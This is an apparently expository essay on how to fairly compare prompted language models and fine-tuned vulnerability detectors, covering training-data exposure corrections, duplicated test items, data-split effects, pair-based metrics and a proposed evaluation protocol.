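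Discoveries in real software show that a system can find flaws, but not how often it raises false alarms. A system that finds ten real vulnerabilities may have produced 20 reports or 2,000. To calculate its precision, somebody has to check all the reports, or at least a random sample. Recall is even harder to measure, because nobody knows how many flaws remain.

These discoveries also become public in time. *HoF-Bench* (2026) took 95 CVEs credited to an AI system from the company AISLE and tested whether other models could find them in the old code. Six of the ten model families found at least 50 of the 95 in one of the settings that allowed four attempts, and the best result was 65. Giving the models extra generated context made them report more suspected flaws, but had only a small and uncertain effect on how many of the 95 they found. Some of the additional reports may have described real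 flaws that weren't on the list, so a tester couldn't count them all as false alarms.

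## Comparing prompted models fairly with fine-tuned detectors

New test items help most when a tester uses them for every system in a comparison. Many papers compare prompted models with fine-tuned detectors, and test items can leak into the training of each in different ways. A prompted model may have learned a public fix in pretraining, while a detector may have trained on a copy or near-copy of the test function, along with its label.

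For `ethtool_cmis_module_poll()`, a prompted model might have trained on Ammepalli's e-mail about the missing asterisk, while a detector might have trained on a dataset row that labels the same function vulnerable. A detector built on a recent language model could have trained on both. For example, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned StarCoder2 on Big-Vul, whose newest fixes date from 2019. StarCoder2's pretraining code came from an archive dated 2023.

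### Correcting a score for exposure

If e is the share of test items that a model was exposed to, its overall accuracy is a weighted average:

accuracy = (1 − e) × clean + e × exposed

Here "clean" is its accuracy on unexposed items and "exposed" is its accuracy on the others. Rearranging gives:

clean = (accuracy − e × exposed) / (1 − e)

Suppose a prompted model scores 0.70 and a detector 0.66. If the prompted model was exposed to 30% of the items and got 95% of those right, its clean accuracy is:

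(0.70 − 0.3 × 0.95) / 0.7 = 0.59

The detector now appears to be ahead. But if 30% of the test items also have copies in the detector's training data, and it gets 95% of those right, its clean accuracy is:

(0.66 − 0.3 × 0.95) / 0.7 = 0.54

The prompted model is ahead again. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why correcting only one side can be worse than correcting neither.

The result depends heavily on both assumptions. This is the prompted model's clean accuracy under four of them:

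| Share of items exposed | 80% of exposed items right | 95% of exposed items right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.59 |

If the detector has no exposure and the prompted model gets 95% of exposed items right, the prompted model loses its lead once about 14% of the items are exposed.

The best available hint about realistic values comes from He and colleagues, who found that renaming cut Claude Opus 4.8's recognition of CVEs by 9 percentage points and its success rate by 3. If the whole loss came from the CVEs it no longer recognized, renaming lowered its success rate on those by about 33 points. A bonus of that size on 10% of the items would account for only about 3 points of the prompted model's 0.70, so the model would keep its lead without it. However, the task in that study was to write programs that detect a flaw, and the model may have been exposed to many CVEs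 that it couldn't name.

The formula also has limits. Exposed items may be famous bugs that are easier to detect, so a high score on them may not be due only to memory. The two systems can also have different clean items. If each has 30% exposure, between 40% and 70% of the items could be clean for both, and only those items allow a direct comparison. The formula doesn't work for F1, because the overall F1 isn't a weighted average of the F1 scores on exposed and clean items. A tester who wants a clean F1 has to recalculate it from the clean items.

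### What leaked labels do to a detector

Evertz and colleagues measured how much a detector gains from leaked test items. They split Devign, DiverseVul and PrimeVul each into 60% training, 20% validation and 20% test data, then fine-tuned CodeT5+, a language model for code, on each training set. They also fine-tuned five more models per dataset for ten epochs (complete passes over the training data), adding 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the test set.

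F1 rose almost linearly with the leaked share, gaining 0.08–0.11 from the first 20%. This is roughly what we would expect if the model memorized the leaked functions and learned little from them about the rest. CodeT5+ read only the first 512 tokens of each function, and most vulnerable functions in PrimeVul are longer than that, so the model could have memorized some labels without receiving the flawed line.

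The experiment is a reasonable guide to the effect of duplicates in a detector's training data, because those duplicates also come with labels and the detector trains on them once per epoch. Like RustMizan's deliberately contaminated models, it is a poor guide to the effect of pretraining exposure, which involves far fewer repetitions and usually no labels. Large models memorize more than small ones, though, so pretraining exposure could still have a substantial effect on a prompted model.

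Evertz and colleagues describe their case-study results as illustrative lower bounds. But for pretraining exposure to the same share of items, 0.08–0.11 seems more likely to be too high than too low, so a tester shouldn't subtract that amount from a prompted model's F1 as a standard correction.

### Copies in the training split

Ding and colleagues found that exact copies of training functions made up 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions in CVEfixes, 12.7% in Big-Vul, 3.3% in DiverseVul and 0.6% in the public Devign data. They removed all such copies from PrimeVul.

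They also compared the same models on Big-Vul and PrimeVul. These are three of the F1 scores, in percent:

| Detector | Trained and tested on Big-Vul | Trained on Big-Vul, tested on PrimeVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 62.9 | 4.5 | 20.9 |
| UniXcoder | 65.5 | 1.9 | 21.4 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 68.3 | 3.1 | 18.1 |

Exact copies probably explain only a small part of these drops. Suppose StarCoder2's precision and recall on Big-Vul were both 68.3% and it caught every copied function. Removing the 12.7 copies from every 100 vulnerable test functions would leave 87.3, of which it caught 55.6. F1 would fall by less than five points, from 68.3% to 63.7%.

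Training on PrimeVul instead of Big-Vul raised StarCoder2's score on PrimeVul by 15 points, which means much of the drop to 3.1% came from the mismatch between the two datasets. Big-Vul labels many non-vulnerable functions as vulnerable, and a detector trained on it learns to reproduce those labels. PrimeVul also has a smaller share of vulnerable functions, which tends to lower F1.

Random splits can leak information even when the training and test sets share no exact copies. Ding and colleagues found commits that fixed the same mistake in several functions, some of which were in the training set and others in the test set. A random split can also put a patched function in the training set and its older, vulnerable version in the test set.

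Copies had a much larger effect in a study of vulnerability repair. In *R+R*, Yadav and Wilson (2025) checked the data behind VulRepair, a model that writes security fixes, after noticing that some of its repairs used information available only in the fixed code. The dataset combined Big-Vul and CVEfixes, which overlap, and about half of the distinct test items (796 of 1,615) were also in the training set.

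VulRepair had a reported accuracy of 44%, counting only repairs that exactly matched the developers' own. Accuracy fell to 13% when Yadav and Wilson removed from the test set the items it shared with the training set, and to 9% when they removed those items from the training set instead. The second change also left the model with less training data.

The model's accuracy on the copied items works out to roughly 76%, given that 49% of the items were copied, overall accuracy was 44% and accuracy on clean items was 13%. Memorization helps more here than in a yes-or-no test, because a model is unlikely to guess an exact repair.

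Some copies were hard to find because each item began with a tag for the type of flaw, and Big-Vul and CVEfixes sometimes tagged the same function differently. Ignoring the tags raised the number of shared items from 796 to 923. Yadav and Wilson also found that a general bug-fix collection, which another team had used for pretraining, contained 511 test items from a related vulnerability dataset. Comparing only the final training and test sets would have missed that overlap.

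Two datasets with different names can still overlap. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* reports that 69.8% of PrimeVul's vulnerabilities also appear in DiverseVul, so training a detector on DiverseVul could expose it to most of them before it is tested on PrimeVul.

That study also built BenchVul, a manually checked test set covering 25 dangerous types of flaw, and removed its overlap with the training sets. UniXcoder trained on Big-Vul scored 0.776 on Big-Vul's own test items but 0.519 on BenchVul. When it was trained on CVEfixes, its score fell from 0.713 on CVEfixes to 0.607 on BenchVul. When it was trained on TitanVul, the study's own filtered collection, its score rose from 0.584 on TitanVul to 0.767 on BenchVul. A high score on a dataset's own test split is therefore a poor basis for choosing a detector.

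The TitanVul result may be somewhat inflated. TitanVul and BenchVul draw on the same seven public datasets, and the researchers used language models to filter both. Adding synthetic training examples raised the score to 0.874, but BenchVul includes examples from the same generator. A detector could benefit from a shared style even if no function appears in both sets.

### How the split changes the ranking

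JavaVulBench shows how much a detector's score can depend on the data split. Szolnoki and Antal fine-tuned four models on several splits. The project split keeps each project entirely in either the training set or the test set. The time split uses CVEs from before 2023 for training and those from July 2023 onward for testing.

| Detector | F1, random split | F1, project split | F1, time split |
|---|---|---|---|
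| UniXcoder | 0.446 | 0.298 | 0.171 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.343 | 0.256 | 0.097 |
| CodeBERT | 0.422 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.341 | 0.062 | 0.335 |

UniXcoder's F1 fell by a third when its training data excluded the test projects, and by more than half when it was tested on later vulnerabilities. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B did very badly on new projects but almost as well on later CVEs as on the random split. The splits clearly test different things, so a detector can do well on one and badly on another.

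It isn't clear how much of the drop between the random and project splits comes from near-copies. Szolnoki and Antal also made a split meant to remove near-duplicates with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8, but they say it is currently equivalent to the random one. That is odd, because the dataset pairs thousands of vulnerable methods with their patched versions, and many of these pairs should be at least that similar. The filter may have failed to remove copies, or the drop may come from conventions that methods in the same project share.

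Szolnoki and Antal also tested prompted models on the project split. GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.419 and Claude Sonnet 4 had 0.416, both well above UniXcoder's 0.298. But the prompted models' scores come from a sample of only 200 methods, while the fine-tuned detectors' scores cover all 4,167. Szolnoki and Antal warn that the two tables are not a single leaderboard, although they also write that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 surpass every encoder baseline.

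If the 200-method sample has the same share of vulnerable methods as the whole dataset, it contains about 34 vulnerable methods. If GPT-4o raised 52 alarms and 18 were correct, its F1 would be 0.419. Catching four more vulnerable methods with no extra false alarms would raise its F1 to 0.489. Running the fine-tuned detectors on the same 200 methods would at least remove differences between the test sets.

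The decision threshold also affects the comparison. CodeBERT's F1 was zero because it gave no method a vulnerability score above 0.5. PR-AUC, which summarizes precision and recall across all thresholds, was 0.347 for CodeBERT and 0.349 for Claude Sonnet 4. The samples differ, so the similar PR-AUCs don't show that the two are equally good, but CodeBERT evidently ranked methods better than its F1 suggests. A tester can avoid this problem by setting each detector's threshold on validation data from projects outside the test set.

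Project splits also affect the two sides unequally. They keep labelled code from the test projects out of a detector's fine-tuning data, but a prompted model's pretraining data may still include those projects, their fixes and their advisories. If a prompted model outperforms the detector on such a split, the tester still has to check for this exposure, which is the purpose of JavaVulBench's date audit.

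### What detectors learn from a dataset

Fine-tuning can give a detector an advantage even if its training set contains no copies of the test items. Huang and colleagues saw this in all five models they trained on vulnerable functions and unrelated normal ones. The models reached an F1 of 81–84% when the normal functions in the test were also unrelated to the vulnerable ones, but wrongly flagged 87–94% of patched versions as vulnerable.

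One example is CVE-2015-0243, a bug in the database PostgreSQL. A loop copies data into a buffer without reducing its count of the remaining space, and the fix adds one line, `len -= res;`. A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B classified the code as vulnerable both with and without that line. It had apparently learned to flag this kind of function without detecting the flaw.

Training on vulnerable–patched pairs helped only a little. Accuracy on the pair data was 54–59%, but a detector that flagged every function as vulnerable would have scored 56%.

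Small changes to the code reduced the detectors' F1, but this may have had little to do with memorization. For one common type of memory error, the fine-tuned Llama model flagged 98% of vulnerable functions and 89% of patched ones in the original code. After changes such as renaming and added comments, it flagged 78% and 70%. It flagged both versions less often, but the gap between them barely changed.

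Detectors can also learn how fixes usually look. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, found that the patched version was longer in 87.5% of their pairs, since fixes often add a check. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of 67 models and measured how often it gave the vulnerable version a higher score than the patched one. The median was 78% on pairs of similar length, but 55% on pairs where the fix had removed code. Such a classifier seems to rely largely on code that patches add.

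Unlike a fine-tuned detector, a prompted model hasn't been trained on the dataset's patterns, so the comparison favors the detector if those patterns don't hold elsewhere. Including fixes that remove or replace code would reveal this advantage. The tester should also report results against patched functions and unrelated functions separately, because a detector that excels in one of these comparisons can be useless in the other.

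### Detectors and open models on VentiVul

VentiVul, the set of 200 CVEs from May 2025 onward, provides the most useful published comparison of the two approaches on newer vulnerabilities. Lu and Lagaisse used it to test two detectors, each trained separately on four older datasets. LineVul is a fine-tuned CodeBERT, while ReVeal represents code as a graph. They also prompted four open-weight models. These are some of the results, in percent:

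| System | F1, all functions | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ReVeal, trained on Big-Vul | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| LineVul, trained on Big-Vul | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| LineVul, trained on Devign | 3.9 | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, with worked examples | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, without examples | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| Flagging every function | 3.9 | 0 |

Only 263 of the 13,326 functions are vulnerable, so flagging every function gives an F1 of 2 × 263 / (263 + 13,326), or 3.9%. None of the systems scored much higher, and all of them got fewer than 6% of the pairs right.

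LineVul had scored an F1 of 91% on Big-Vul. Vulnerable functions make up 6% of Big-Vul but only 2% of VentiVul. That difference alone would lower LineVul's F1 only to about 89% if its rates of correct and false alarms stayed the same. Pretraining contamination is unlikely to explain the 91%, because CodeBERT's pretraining data had no C or C++. Copies, noisy labels and familiarity with the projects are more plausible explanations. The details of training and data preparation must also matter, because Ding and colleagues got only 62.9% from CodeBERT on Big-Vul.

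LineVul's results also differed sharply between VentiVul's two projects, which a single average would hide. The version trained on Big-Vul flagged at least one vulnerable function for 76% of the Chromium CVEs but for none of the Linux CVEs. VentiVul's vulnerabilities are newer than the training data, but its projects aren't necessarily new to the detectors, since Big-Vul also contains Linux code.

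These results don't show that ReVeal beat the prompted models, because its score leaves out functions that its preprocessing couldn't handle, whereas the 5.4% for Mistral counts unusable answers as wrong. When Lu and Lagaisse left out unusable answers for the prompted models too, the best F1 was 8.2%, from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They also limited answers to 384 tokens and turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode, which may have lowered the prompted models' scores. The four models' training cutoffs are unknown, but with scores this low, memorization is unlikely to have raised them much.

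*PatchCon* (2026) describes another test of detectors on 111 of VentiVul's Linux pairs. None of the CVEs appeared in the training data, which was also from Linux and ended more than a year earlier. Every detector did worse than on its original test set. Those built on pretrained language models flagged almost everything, so their pair accuracy was close to zero. PatchCon, which its developers had trained to separate vulnerable functions from their patched versions, did best.

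### The missing test of frontier models

No published study appears to have compared current frontier models with fine-tuned detectors on the same post-cutoff pairs. Each existing study provides only part of this comparison.

Cichoń and Dmitruk tested recent models on pairs, but nearly all of their public test data predates the models. The results cover four models on 1,000 pairs. The net score is the share of correct pairs minus the share of reversed pairs.

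| Model | Both right | Both flagged | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 21.7 points | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 15.8 points | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 9.5 points | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 9.2 points | 0.67 |

GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 had the same F1 after rounding, but Grok got more than twice as many pairs right. Across seven models and six sets of pairs, F1 closely followed how often a model flagged both versions in a pair (a rank correlation of 0.86) and had little relation to pair accuracy (0.16). Comparing a prompted model and a detector by F1 alone could therefore favor whichever flags more code.

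Claude Opus 4.8 got 9% of PrimeVul's pairs right and Grok 4.3 got 18%, compared with the 2.3% that Ding and colleagues reported for their fine-tuned StarCoder2. These scores don't show how much of the difference comes from skill. PrimeVul had been public since 2024, so the prompted models could have trained on it, whereas StarCoder2's fine-tuning data contained no copies of the vulnerable test functions. StarCoder2 also had a strong tendency to label everything safe, which a different threshold might have changed.

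Cichoń and Dmitruk also tested seven open models that had received extra training for security. None had a net score above 4 points. But the test required a fixed verdict line, and one of these models, VulnLLM-R-7B, answered in its own training format for 27% of functions. When language models read its full answers, its pair accuracy rose from 7% to 12%. A fair comparison should let each system answer in the format it was trained to use.

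*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) reports that six frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, wrongly flagged 10–50% of safe functions, while one specialized model wrongly flagged 9.7% and had a precision of 90%. Dahiya and colleagues see this as evidence for specialized models. But a model can also have a low false-alarm rate because it flags less code, so a comparison needs recall too. It also needs a check for overlap between the specialized model's training data and the test.

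Other studies use newer vulnerabilities but don't test yes-or-no verdicts on pairs. The ten new CVEs in *Revelio* came out after Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were released, and the agent has to write an input that crashes the vulnerable build but not the fixed one. This is a strong check that the agent has found the right bug, but ten CVEs are too few for a ranking. The agent can also test its input, which a function-level detector can't do.

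*Bulkhead* (2026) shows that a test set chosen to postdate one model's training cutoff may not postdate another's. Its developers chose 25 CVEs disclosed after 30 September 2024, the training cutoff of GPT-5.1, which their system uses. They compared the system with two coding agents running GPT-5.6-Sol and GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3's stated cutoff is January 2026, so its training data could include some of the same CVEs. This contamination would favor the competitors, yet Bulkhead found 23 of the vulnerabilities while they found 13 and 11. Contamination is therefore unlikely to explain Bulkhead's lead, but a different result would have been hard to interpret.

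### A protocol for both sides

The tester should evaluate every system on the same set of new pairs. These should come only from fixes that first became public after the latest pretraining cutoff among all the models, including the ones the detectors were fine-tuned from. The test should also include unrelated functions from the same period, scored separately from the pairs.

The tester should train the detectors on older fixes from other projects. The vulnerable and fixed versions of a function, and all functions from one commit, should stay on the same side of the split. The tester should also search the data from every stage of the detector's training for exact and near-copies of the test functions. A company that plans to train a detector on its own past fixes can add a second detector trained on older code from the test projects. The difference between the two detectors' scores shows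 how much familiarity with a project helps.

Prompted models and fine-tuned detectors should have the same opportunity for tuning. Prompts, worked examples and decision thresholds should all come from one validation set that is separate from the test set. Failing to give a usable answer should count as a failure for every system, including when a detector can't process a function. Also reporting scores that exclude these failures helps readers distinguish formatting problems from wrong verdicts.

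**Report exposure separately for each model.** Suppose a tester has 520 pairs, 40 for each month from November 2025 to November 2026. The exposure report could look like this, with invented counts:

| System | Pretraining cutoff | Pairs possibly in pretraining data | Pairs with near-copies in labelled training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, prompted | June 2026 | 360 | Not applicable |
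| Qwen3.8 27B, prompted | September 2025 | 0 | Not applicable |
| Detector fine-tuned from Qwen3.8 27B | September 2025 | 0 | 18 |

With a one-month margin, only 160 pairs are new to Claude Opus 5.5. If six of those have near-copies in the detector's training data, 154 remain for comparing all three systems. The two Qwen systems can also be compared on the 502 pairs without near-copies. Because both systems start from the same model, that comparison is a better test of what fine-tuning adds.

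**Report all four pair outcomes and the uncertainty.** The main results should be pair accuracy and the net score, with F1 as a supplement. When two systems take the same test, the margin of error for a small difference in pair accuracy is approximately:

1.96 × √(d / n)

Here n is the number of pairs and d is the share of those pairs that exactly one of the systems gets right. If d is 20%, the margin is about 7 points with 154 pairs and 4 points with 480. VentiVul's 263 pairs would give a margin of about 5 points, almost as large as the best pair accuracy on that benchmark.

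The formula treats the pairs as independent, so if many come from the same project, the tester should resample whole projects instead. Cichoń and Dmitruk recommend ranking one model above another only when the interval for the difference between the two excludes zero. In their own results, only 3 of 36 pairs of neighboring models met this condition.
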